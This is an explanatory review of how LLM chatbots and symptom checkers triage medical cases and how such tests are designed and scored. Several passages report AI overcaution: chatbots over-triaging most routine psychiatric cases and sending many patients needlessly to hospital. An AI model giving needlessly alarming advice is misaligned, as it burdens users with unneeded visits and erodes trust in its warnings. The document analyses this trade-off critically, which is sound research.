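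ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged and over-triaged less often than the other two. Moving the threshold for calling a case urgent reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the model must also have been better at telling urgent cases from the rest. Among the urology models, Ant Afu had the least under-triage but the second most over-triage, which is what a lower threshold would produce. However, differences in overall accuracy between any two urology models could be due to chance.

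Four of the urology models missed no emergencies. Their only under-triage was advising people to stay at home when they needed a routine doctor's visit. The emergencies in this set often had hallmark features, such as a twisted testicle or a complete inability to urinate, and the cases gave fairly complete information. Most of the respiratory questions came from real patients, which may be one reason the models tested on them did worse.

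Even correct urgency advice can come with unsafe instructions. In a case of a trapped foreskin with signs of a failing blood supply, the responses from Kimi and DeepSeek correctly recommended going to an emergency department, but they also included detailed instructions for pushing the foreskin back by hand. A patient who kept trying this could delay treatment.

### The price of too many warnings

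In a study of psychiatric cases by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 763 of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers (97.1%) were over-triage, meaning the advice was too urgent. The chatbots over-triaged 54% of routine cases and 80% of those that needed assessment within a week. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. They ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in the thresholds they used between levels. Any two clinicians chose the same level only 63% of the time, so some of the apparent over-triage may have been reasonable caution.

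Older LLMs had this problem too. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* tested them on cases chosen to resemble what people actually ask. Their advice was at least as urgent as necessary 95.6% of the time, but they identified only about 6% of the cases suited to self-care, so they were almost no help to someone asking whether they could safely stay at home.

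The size of the problem depends on how many users have an emergency. Several models tested by Yamin and colleagues caught 94–100% of emergencies by default but needlessly sent 12–28% of other patients to hospital. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users have an emergency. A model that catches 19 of them with a false-alarm rate of 12% sends about 118 people needlessly, while one that catches all 20 with a rate of 28% sends about 274. Catching the extra emergency adds more than 150 needless visits, which does more harm than good if missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit.

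C can also grow with the number of users. For one person, a needless visit may mean a bill, a lost day's work and a frightening evening. When a chatbot gives the same cautious advice to millions, needless visits also cause crowding, so a threshold that suits each patient separately may be too low for all of them together.

Users may also learn to ignore warnings if false alarms are frequent. Weilnhammer and colleagues raise this possibility, though none of these studies measured it. In the earlier study of checker users, three in four followed the advice. If frequent false alarms cut that to 60%, a checker that flagged every emergency would get 60% of those patients to hospital. A checker that flagged 94% of emergencies would get about 70% there if three in four users still followed its advice.

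### Changing the threshold

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how to weigh the two errors. Yamin and colleagues did this in plain language, for example by stating that missing an emergency is ten times as serious as a needless referral. On the larger set of cases, GPT-5-mini then referred roughly 30% more of the emergencies to hospital, while needless referrals rose only slightly. Stronger models had less to gain because their default advice was already close to the best trade-off their probability estimates allowed, so catching more emergencies mostly meant making more needless referrals.

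Models also differ in how well they follow such an instruction. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering came close to the requested ratio, Claude models shifted toward it but fell short, and the smallest models hardly changed when they answered without reasoning. A more detailed prompt isn't necessarily better. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the definitions of the four urgency levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the chatbots caught slightly more emergencies (96.2% instead of 94.4%) and over-triaged somewhat less.

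A company could instead have the model estimate the probability and let a separate program apply the threshold. Most of the models Yamin and colleagues tested gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so outcomes given a 10% probability, for example, didn't occur 10% of the time. The company would therefore have to choose the threshold using cases that clinicians had reviewed, and recheck it whenever the model or its users changed.

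### Fixed red-flag rules

A red-flag rule sends everyone with a given symptom or combination of symptoms to emergency care, whichever diagnosis is ranked first. Gökmen and colleagues propose such rules for fever with severe joint pain and for deformity after an injury, and would block the chatbot from offering reassurance in those cases, but they didn't test the rules. In principle, rules prevent all the patterns above, because a reassuring sign can't cancel the warning, the recommendation can't be less urgent than the text, and the advice doesn't depend on the intended reader.

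The best evidence from real messages comes from a service that supports nurses. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes the service, a WhatsApp line run by the non-profit Noora Health. In its first system, a language model classified cases as emergencies using a list of danger signs. In the new system, the model only extracts symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy, and 231 rules written by clinicians determine whether the case is an emergency. For instance, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first.

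On 427 test messages, the share of emergencies caught rose from 56.5% to 81.0%, which still left about one in five missed. The published scores imply about 36 more emergencies caught and about 29 more false alarms, a good trade under almost any plausible weighting of the two errors. Giving the same rules to the language model and letting it decide worked about as well, so the gain came mainly from the rules. The advantage of the separate program is that clinicians can see which rule caused a mistake and correct it, and they added 48 rules after launch. However, the service's own clinicians both wrote the rules and labelled the messages, which favours the new system.

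Rules can reduce over-triage as well. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, had GPT-5.2 work through the guidelines that nurses use for telephone triage. The model answers each question in a guideline, and the most urgent question answered yes determines the advice. On 566 written scenarios, over-triage fell from 44% when the model decided alone to 2%, and accuracy rose from 47% to 95%. But the owners of the guidelines wrote the scenarios, each to test one particular question, and the researchers' company is their development partner. The test shows that a model can follow a guideline accurately, but it is weaker evidence of how well the guideline would serve patients who describe their symptoms badly.

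That system also treats anything missing from the nurse's note as absent, which is reasonable only because a nurse has already asked the questions. A symptom checker that uses such rules would first have to ask about every red flag the patient hasn't mentioned.

### Advice on when to return

Doctors use "safety-netting" to mean telling a patient which changes should bring them back, and how quickly. It works by lowering M. If good return advice reduced the harm of a missed emergency from 50 times that of a needless visit to 10 times, the threshold would rise from 2% to 9%, and more people could safely wait at home. In the respiratory study, when a question called for such advice, ChatGPT-5.5 gave it in full in 88% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 79% and Grok 4.1 in 70%.

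The benefit of advice about when to return for care depends on the illness giving a warning while there is still time to act. Claude included such advice in the gangrene case, but the signs it listed were signs that the infection was already advancing. In Harada's audit, the advice on what to do if an urgent case got worse often still didn't recommend emergency care.

The wording and position of the advice also matter. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of whether chatbots give the right advice at each point in a conversation, treats about 225 words as already long for someone with symptoms. Cai and colleagues suggest prompting the model to begin with one simple sentence on whether the person needs emergency care, then give the most important reason.

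The chatbot told the woman to see a doctor if the pain was no better in a week, but it didn't list any danger signs. It could have written: "Go to an emergency department now if you are breathless at rest, feel faint or cough up blood, or if one leg is swollen or you have had an operation in the past month." The last two conditions already applied to her, so she would have had a reason to go even though the chatbot had never asked about them.

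## How is a test on written cases designed, and what can its numbers show?

A vignette is a short written patient case used as a test item. A researcher enters it into a symptom checker, or gives it to a simulated patient, and compares the advice with the reference standard. *Symptom checkers* (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) examined systematic reviews in which about two-thirds of the studies used vignettes. Vignettes cost little, put no patient at risk, and let researchers include as many heart attack cases as they need.

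For a decade, most researchers followed the method of Semigran and colleagues, and many reused their 45 cases. *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) proposes a replacement, the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF), and a checklist for it. Under SCARF, testers first state which decision and which users the results should apply to. They then sample cases that match, have physicians set the correct answers, and try the cases on a few checkers to remove poor ones. At least two people enter every case into every checker. The testers sort the advice into three levels (emergency, non-emergency and self-care) and report a fixed set of measures. A checker that does well goes on to a study with users and then to a clinical trial, because a test on written cases measures only the advice, not what people do with it.

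### Choosing the cases

Textbook cases tend to be clearer than the complaints people bring to a symptom checker. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (2024) instead used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask physicians about their symptoms. From 8,794 collected posts, researchers drew 45 at random to match the mix of complaints that users enter into a checker. Five LLMs averaged 68% accuracy on these cases and 58% on those of Semigran and colleagues. The models' ranking also changed, with Llama 2 moving from last place to second.

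The published percentages imply that only two of the 45 new cases were emergencies. A set that mirrors ordinary use contains very few emergencies, the cases that matter most for safety, so a tester needs a second set with many more of them. The largest test in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite problem. It used records of 10,030 emergency department visits, all of which ended in a hospital admission, and only 43 patients were at the two least urgent of five levels, so it can't show whether a system recognizes people who could safely stay at home.

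Removing poor cases can also weaken a safety test. The SCARF procedure, which *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research* (2024) describes in more detail, drops cases on which checkers' results don't correlate with their overall scores. This makes sense for ranking checkers, but a case that good checkers fail and poor ones pass could be an emergency with misleading symptoms, which a safety test should keep. Kopka and Feufel make a similar exception for cases that no checker solves, keeping them if physicians can solve them.

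The cases may also have been in the model's training data. Semigran and colleagues' cases and answers have been public since 2015, and a chatbot with web search could look them up. The RepVig researchers therefore recommend writing new cases continually and not publishing the solutions. The Reddit posts they used only partly solve the problem, since physicians' replies on the forum are also public. One way to check for memorization is to change a decisive fact in an old case and see whether the advice changes with it.

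### Writing the cases as patients would

A clinician might describe the woman with the blood clot as "a 46-year-old, twelve days after knee surgery, with pleuritic chest pain, exertional dyspnoea and unilateral calf swelling". That description includes the two facts she left out and uses terms that point to an embolism, so a system could diagnose it correctly and still miss the clot when working from her own account. A vignette that begins "I think I've pulled a muscle in my side" is a better test, provided that the full facts are in a case file and the system has to ask for them.

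A written case, or vignette, will never cover everything a system might ask. Ilicki and colleagues told the physicians playing patients to deny any symptom not in the vignette. Even so, five of the vignettes were too vague to use. One described a cough and a chest that "feels heavy" but left out whether the patient was breathless at rest or only when walking, and the urgency depended on that.

Heerschap and colleagues compared two systems on 40 vignettes. One used an LLM throughout, and the other combined a statistical model with yes-or-no questions. When the second system asked about a symptom that the hospital notes didn't mention, the simulated patient answered "no". In total, 78% of its answers were "no", and nobody could tell how many of these were real denials. The test had treated unmentioned symptoms as absent, an error that symptom checkers can also make. Kopka and Feufel recommend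 answering "not sure" when the case doesn't contain the information.

*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* (2022) also notes that vignette tests may overestimate accuracy in real use, because the people who enter the cases do it more neatly than patients would. *Sense and Sensitivity* measured the effect of wording alone by rewriting cases to sound more emotional or more anxious, or by changing or removing the patient's gender. It included only cases where the majority of physicians gave the same advice for both versions. Physicians' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. Both models are now old, but the method works for any model.

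### Who sets the right answer?

Physicians often disagree about how urgent a case is, even in their own specialty. The following comparisons come from tools used in clinics and hospitals, where physicians usually have more information than a symptom checker does.

- Four rheumatologists sorted the same 20 referrals for *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (2026). Any two of them chose the same category 68% of the time, and all four agreed on half the cases. Pairs were within one category of each other 98% of the time.
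- Three senior emergency physicians disagreed on 155 of 657 cases (24%) in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (2026).
- Two ophthalmologists who judged eye complaints for *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool* (2026) had a kappa of only 0.22. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The researchers suggest that their narrow urgency categories were one reason.

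A reference standard set by a single physician would reflect that physician's habits. Kopka and Feufel recommend two panels that rate the cases independently and then discuss them until they agree. Discussion produces one answer per case but hides how uncertain that answer was, so it helps to publish the original votes too.

A majority vote can also make physicians look more consistent than they are. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, individual physicians matched the majority of three on about 90% of yes-or-no questions. But each physician's own vote counts toward the majority, so the figure could never fall below 67%. A match rate of 90.5% means the three split on more than a quarter of the questions.

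Alternatives to a panel have their own weaknesses. Heerschap and colleagues used the urgency level that a triage nurse had recorded, but the nurse had seen the patient and measured vital signs, and the tested systems had done neither. They rejected later outcomes such as intensive care or death, because a patient who rightly receives urgent treatment may avoid both. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues want a panel to judge each case after following the patient for some time. This is the strongest standard for real illnesses, but it can't be used for invented patients because they have no later course to follow.

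### Which answers count as acceptable?

More than one answer may be reasonable at first contact, because deciding between them would take a scan or a blood test. A panel can therefore set a range for each case, from the least to the most urgent advice it would accept. It should do so before anyone sees the system's output, since the range can change the score a great deal. In the study by Heerschap and colleagues, the LLM system chose the recorded urgency level in 57.5% of the 10,030 visits. Its score rose to 86.1% when the researchers also accepted answers one level too urgent, because nearly all of its over-triage, which made up 29.5% of its answers, then counted as correct.

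Merging urgency levels has a similar effect. The Swedish checker made 34 errors in 390 trials on a five-level scale, and in 21 of them it confused one of the three middle levels with another. Merging those three levels would raise its measured accuracy from 91% to 97%. But in 14 of those 21 trials, the checker advised an assessment within 24 hours for someone who needed one within a few hours. SCARF's three levels make studies easier to compare but can hide such delays, so Kopka and Feufel suggest repeating the analysis with the finer levels.

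It makes sense to base the range on what the patient would do. The LLM system gave 67% of the most urgent hospital patients a less urgent level, nearly always the next one down. That could matter inside an emergency department, but for someone at home, both levels would presumably mean going to hospital at once. A one-level error from "emergency department" to "appointment this week" is far more dangerous.

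The measures in SCARF include overall accuracy, accuracy at each urgency level, safety, the tendency to over-triage, and the share of cases that get an answer. A full table of the correct levels against the levels advised is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can then apply a different range themselves, as in the Swedish example.

### Running each case more than once

Kopka and Feufel leave open how a test should deal with an LLM's varying answers to the same case. Heerschap and colleagues ran each of their 40 vignettes 20 times. On average, the LLM system gave its most common urgency level for a vignette in 85% of runs. The system with the statistical model gave the same level every time, but on the larger set of hospital visits it under-triaged 30% of patients, compared with 13% for the LLM system.

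When several people enter the same case, SCARF combines their results by majority vote. Using this method for repeated runs of an LLM is risky. If a system sends a heart attack patient to hospital in seven runs out of ten, the majority vote is correct, but three in ten such patients would get the wrong advice. The share of unsafe runs measures that risk better.

### A worked example

*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, 2026) reports a test that follows most of these steps. The system was Verily's Personal Health Assistant, running on GPT-5.4-mini, and Verily did not change it during the test. An LLM helped write 800 cases from a published set of telephone triage protocols for nurses. About half were meant to be urgent, three-eighths non-urgent, and the rest suitable for self-care. Removing duplicates and two patients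 under 18 left 772 cases.

For each case, a simulated patient talked with the system, which also received a medical history. Five physicians were assigned to judge the urgency without seeing the system's advice, and every case had at least three ratings. The most common rating became the reference standard, and ties went to the more urgent level. The company had set three limits in advance. To pass, the whole 95% confidence interval had to lie below the limit.

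| Measure | What counted as an error | Limit | Result (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent under-triage | Less urgent advice for an urgent case | 5% | 28 of 406, 6.9% (4.6–9.8%) |
| Non-urgent under-triage | Self-care for a case that needed a non-urgent visit | 15% | 56 of 305, 18.4% (14.2–23.2%) |
| Over-triage | Advice that was too urgent for a non-urgent or self-care case | 30% | 40 of 364, 11.0% (8.0–14.7%) |

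The system failed both limits for under-triage and passed the one for over-triage. Everyone who ran the study worked for Verily, so setting the limits in advance was especially useful. It kept the company from choosing a more lenient standard after seeing the results. The limits are partly a matter of judgment, because no accepted standard exists for this kind of system. The researchers drew on guidance for trauma care and studies of telephone and digital triage.

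To pass, a system's observed error rate must be well below the limit. With 406 urgent cases, the confidence interval lies entirely below 5% only if the system misses 11 or fewer (2.7%). A small test could therefore fail a good system. Even if the system performed as well as the researchers had assumed, the planned 800 cases gave it only about a 71% chance of meeting all three limits. Failing doesn't prove that the true error rate is above the limit. The interval for urgent under-triage includes 5%, so the true rate could be lower.

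Most of the dangerous errors occurred where physicians disagreed. The system under-triaged 3 of the 312 urgent cases with a unanimous panel (1.0%) and 25 of the other 94 (27%). Some of those 25 may be borderline cases in which the system's advice was reasonable, and others may be real emergencies that are hard to recognize. The panel's votes aren't enough to tell which are which. Reporting only the unanimous cases would have made the system look much safer. When tied votes were assigned to the less urgent level instead, the under-triage rate for urgent cases fell only to 5.6%, which was still too high to pass.

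The system may do worse with real users, because every simulated patient had a detailed medical history that included a visit in the past year. Many young adults have no such record.

### What zero missed emergencies means

Suppose that a system gets every emergency in a test right. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent emergencies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

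(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Emergencies tested, none missed | Highest compatible miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 78% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Kopka and Feufel recommend at least 45 vignettes, a number they chose because one person can write and enter that many. If a third are emergencies, a symptom checker that misses none of them could still have a miss rate of up to 18%. The urology test by Cai and colleagues had 25 emergencies, so the four models that missed none could still miss up to 11% of similar cases. With 300 emergencies and no misses, the limit falls to 1%, but only for the kinds of emergencies in the test. One miss would raise it to about 1.6%.

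These figures assume independent cases, and running the same case again doesn't provide a new one. If a system misses an embolism because it doesn't ask about surgery, it will probably miss it on the next run too. The design effect measures how much information the repeats lose:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per case and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs of the same case. ρ is 0 if runs of the same case are no more alike than runs of different cases, and 1 if they always have the same result. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 60 emergencies, five runs each and a ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 300 runs give about as much information as 71 independent cases. If none of the runs is a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as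 about 4%, compared with 1% if all 300 runs were independent. A test with no misses can't be used to estimate ρ, so the tester has to take it from an earlier test.

### Cases from real triage failures

The Swedish study by Ilicki and colleagues, which tested a rule-based checker and not an LLM, shows how much this can matter. Its cases came from 146 reports that healthcare providers sent to the national health inspectorate between 2010 and 2021 about telephone triage errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so. The researchers excluded 77 reports, mainly because they contained too little information, but also some with extremely unusual symptoms. After the test, they dropped five more cases for being too vague, which left 64.

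The 91% accuracy and 94% safety figures come from 390 trials, in which up to seven physicians entered each case. All 25 under-triaged trials came from four cases. Physicians who entered the same case nearly always got the same result, so the correlation within cases (ρ) was close to 0.9. With about six trials per case, the design effect is 1 + 5.1 × 0.9 = 5.6, so the 390 trials are equivalent to about 70 independent ones. The published interval for safety, 91–96%, is calculated as if all 390 were independent. Counting each case once gives four failures out of 64 and an interval of about 85–98%.

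Real failures make good test cases because nobody has to guess what might go wrong. But this test included only cases that a person had got wrong, so it can't show that the checker is safer than the helpline. It leaves out all the calls that nurses handled correctly and the checker might not have. The reference standard was the national triage protocol, on which the checker's own rules are based, so the 91% partly measures how faithfully the software follows that protocol. An LLM given the same cases wouldn't have that advantage, but its training data might include the reports, which are public.

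### A different mix of patients

Overall accuracy is an average, weighted by how many cases the test contains at each urgency level:

overall accuracy = sum of (share of cases at a level × accuracy at that level)

Verily's system gave the right level of advice for 93% of urgent cases, 76% of non-urgent cases and 61% of self-care cases. The table applies these rates to three groups of patients. The last group is hypothetical and meant to resemble people asking from home.

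| Urgent / non-urgent / self-care | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 53% / 40% / 8% (the Verily test) | 84% |
| A third each (as in Semigran and colleagues) | 77% |
| 5% / 35% / 60% (invented) | 68% |

The system is the same in all three rows. If a competitor had an accuracy of 80% on another set of cases, the two totals would not show which system was better.

The mix of cases has less effect on rates for a single urgency level, but the over-triage rate combines two levels. The system gave overly urgent advice in 6% of non-urgent cases and 39% of self-care cases. The combined rate was 11% because the test included few self-care cases. If four in five patients in these two levels needed only self-care, the rate would be about 32%, above the 30% limit that the system met in the test. Accuracy within a level can also differ between the test and real use if the test's emergencies are more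 obvious than those of real users. The same questions about case selection and scoring apply to the vignette test in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged about half of emergencies.

Testing a natural mix of users would require a very large study. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues calculate that measuring an accuracy of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 310 cases at each of four levels of seriousness. They assume that 0.5% of the problems people bring to a symptom checker are acutely life-threatening, so finding 310 of those would take 310 / 0.005 = 62,000 episodes of illness.

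A cheaper approach is to write enough cases at every level and then weight the results. Seidel, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data*, started from 3.2 million contacts with Germany's medical on-call service, about 7% of which were emergencies. They sorted a random sample of 50,000 into groups of similar complaints and made one typical case for each of 514 groups. Each case has a weight equal to the size of its group, so an error on a common complaint counts for more:

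estimated error rate = sum of (weight × error) / sum of weights

where the error is 1 if the system gets the case wrong and 0 if it gets it right. To keep rare dangers in the set, they included small groups if every contact in them was an emergency. The weighted cases still contain too many women, by 13.5 percentage points, and physicians have yet to review them. The weights also describe people who contacted an on-call service because they thought their problem was urgent. A company that runs a chatbot would have to work out its own weights from what its users ask.

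## Did ChatGPT Health really miss half of emergencies?

The best-known result from a vignette test of an LLM is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product from 9 to 11 January 2026, within days of its launch, and reported the result in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The count is correct, but 28 of the 33 responses behind it concern the same invented patient, a 36-year-old with asthma. Later tests found that the required answer format can also change how many emergencies a model appears to miss.

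### The prompt and the 960 responses

The researchers, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as vital signs or laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, and some included a remark from a friend or relative, or an obstacle to care such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses, each in a new conversation.

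ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and D for going to an emergency department now. The prompt required it to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. No letter stood for seeing a doctor that day, so same-day advice had to become C or D. The symptom-only prompt also includes a question about what "these results" might mean, although it contains no results.

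Three physicians set the correct answers. For half the vignettes they accepted one letter, and for the other half two neighbouring letters, such as C or D for a suspected blood clot in the leg. The 52% figure covers only the vignettes for which they accepted D alone.

Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement lists 39 scenarios because the researchers added nine during peer review. Four of the nine were textbook emergencies and five were about suicidal thoughts. Each scenario has two versions with 16 variants each, which makes 1,248 prompts. The main test uses the 960 prompts from the original 30 scenarios.

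### Two emergencies, then six

Only two of the original 30 scenarios had D as the sole correct answer: the asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). The table shows how many responses under-triaged each emergency, including the four added later.

| Scenario | Symptoms only | With findings | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 28 of 32 (88%) |
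| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 128 |
| All six | 15 of 96 | 18 of 96 | 33 of 192 (17%) |

The 17% is no closer to a true miss rate than the 52%. It comes from adding four emergencies with unmistakable signs, and adding four like the asthma case might have raised the figure instead. The researchers also ran the added scenarios on 27 January, by which time OpenAI may have changed the model.

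The under-triage rate depends just as much on which answers the physicians counted as correct. In another 12 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the upper digestive tract, they accepted either C or D. ChatGPT Health chose C, the less urgent option, in 73% of those 384 responses. If the physicians had accepted only D, the under-triage rate across these 12 scenarios and the original two would have been about 70%. Accepting only D would be too strict for some of the 12, but a more cautious panel could reasonably have done so for several of them.

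Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT Health recognizes classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is progressing. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, makes the same distinction in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026). Two scenarios can't establish this. Ketoacidosis also gets worse over time, and ChatGPT Health sent that patient to an emergency department in all 16 responses when it had only the symptoms. Its five errors all occurred when laboratory results confirmed the condition, because it called the case early or mild and treated the normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring. Four of these errors were among the eight variants with a Black patient and one was among the eight with a white patient, a difference that could be due to chance. Race had no significant effect in the study as a whole, but the data could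 not rule out a meaningful one.

The asthma patient has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with findings, the patient's peak flow, a measure of how fast they can breathe out, is 62% of their personal best, and their blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to lower their carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean they are tiring. ChatGPT Health mentioned this warning sign, then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

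According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, no experienced clinician would delay care for such a patient, but a physician who worked on a later replication did not think D was the only defensible answer. The objection is stronger for the symptom-only version, which leaves out the peak flow and carbon dioxide readings but keeps D as the correct answer. That version accounts for 15 of the 33 missed emergencies.

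### Mild cases, remarks and a crisis banner

ChatGPT Health also advised a doctor's visit in 83 of 128 responses (65%) about patients who, according to the physicians, could stay at home. It sent none of them to an emergency department. Rectal bleeding in a young adult accounted for 31 of the 83, and blood in the urine after exercise for 19. ChatGPT Health advised a visit in 95% of responses when it had only the symptoms, and in 34% when the message also included findings such as test results. For a sore throat, it advised a visit in 13 of 16 responses based on symptoms alone, and in none when the message included a negative strep test. The correct answer was to stay at home in both versions, but advising a visit for a test before reassuring someone isn't clearly a mistake.

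Remarks by friends and relatives had a measurable effect only in borderline cases, those with two acceptable answers. The advice differed from the advice for the standard variant in 32 of 240 responses with a remark (13%) and 8 of 240 without one (3%). The paper gives an odds ratio of 11.7, which comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. The counts alone give a smaller one:

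odds ratio = (32/208) / (8/232) = about 4.5

The abstract describes these remarks as minimizing the symptoms, but according to the methods section, some were false alarms. Of the 40 changes in advice, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. In cases that clearly needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was 13% with a remark and 18% without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

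ChatGPT Health also did not reliably show its banner linking to a US suicide and crisis line, which Ramaswamy and colleagues consider possibly its most consequential failure. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. The researchers also argue that the banner was less reliable for patients at higher risk, but the counts support this only weakly. Among patients with active suicidal thoughts, it appeared in 16 of 96 responses for those who had a method in mind and 23 of 96 for those who did not, and each total comes from a single scenario.

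### OpenAI's objection and the reviewers' doubts

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how people usually use ChatGPT for health conversations and was misleading about real-world performance. The company told Medical Economics that it had designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It also told Pulse Today that it continuously updates the model.

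Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a system that misses half of emergencies when given clear information is unlikely to do better with real users' incomplete accounts. Their results give this argument little support. In the two original emergencies, under-triage was 56% with findings and 47% without them. The difference could be due to chance, but adding the findings didn't lower the rate. In a real conversation, the system could also ask about missing facts, which the prompt ruled out.

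The study's published peer reviews contain similar doubts. One reviewer found the prompts unlike anything a patient would write and suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer freely, then sorting its answers into the four levels. The researchers kept the letters to make the results easier to reproduce. They listed the format as a limitation and had not tested any other wording. After the revision, the same reviewer noted that the emergencies still covered only two conditions and that the added ones made the product look better than the paper suggested. The reviewer also thought that 960 responses overstated the size of the test, since most variants hardly changed the advice.

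Another reviewer doubted that people in an emergency would consult a chatbot instead of calling an ambulance. The researchers replied that some will, and that even rare failures can cause harm when many people use a product. They acknowledged that they had tested few emergencies but maintained that the failures they found were unambiguous.

### Letters or sentences

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave other models similar cases in several formats to find out how much the answer format matters. An earlier version, by Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, appeared in March 2026 and tested five models on 17 new scenarios. Its most striking result came from an asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format. The table shows how often the models recommended emergency care.

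| Model | Had to choose a letter | Answered freely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 (16%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 (24%) | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

In smaller tests, the word limit, the ban on questions and the instruction to use only the message each had much less effect than the letters. Across all 17 scenarios, accuracy was 64% with the exam-style prompts and 70% with ordinary messages and free answers.

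This was only a partial replication. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in their region. LLMs had written the scenarios under a physician's direction, and each test consisted of a single message. Two of the tested models also served as the judges that sorted the free-text answers into urgency levels.

The current version of the paper adds a test on the standard variant of each of the original 60 vignettes. The advantage of free-form answers disappeared in this test. Six models received each case in four formats, two of which reworded the case as a patient might write it while keeping all the facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

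| Message and answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The emergencies are the same asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes that produced the 52%. The ketoacidosis vignette without laboratory results shows why results differ so much between the formats. In free answers, the models typically said the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check them. The judges scored only the main recommendation and often recorded these answers as C. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D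 in all 12 responses.

The 50% in the table therefore doesn't confirm the original 52%, although the numbers are close. "Be seen today, and go to an emergency department if your ketones are high" is much safer advice than waiting up to 48 hours, but both count as C. The safety of the conditional advice depends on whether the patient has a ketone test and acts on the result. A physician on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but the sample was small and the researchers had chosen many of the answers because they were hard to classify.

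The models gave new responses in each format, so the test can't separate a change in their advice from a change in how the judges scored it. The researchers now say their first study doesn't support the general claim that natural conversation corrects triage failures. They also changed the study's title, which had attributed the failures to the evaluation format and "not model capability".

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, by Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), examined the internal activity of three small open models to find the source of the format effect. Choosing a letter lowered accuracy on the patient-style cases by 17 percentage points in one model and raised it by 10 in another. The difference in the third could be due to chance. While a model read a case, this activity distinguished emergencies from other cases almost perfectly in both formats, but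 the signal was weaker when the model chose its letter. At least in these models, the format therefore seems to affect how a model turns its assessment into an answer more than how it represents the case.

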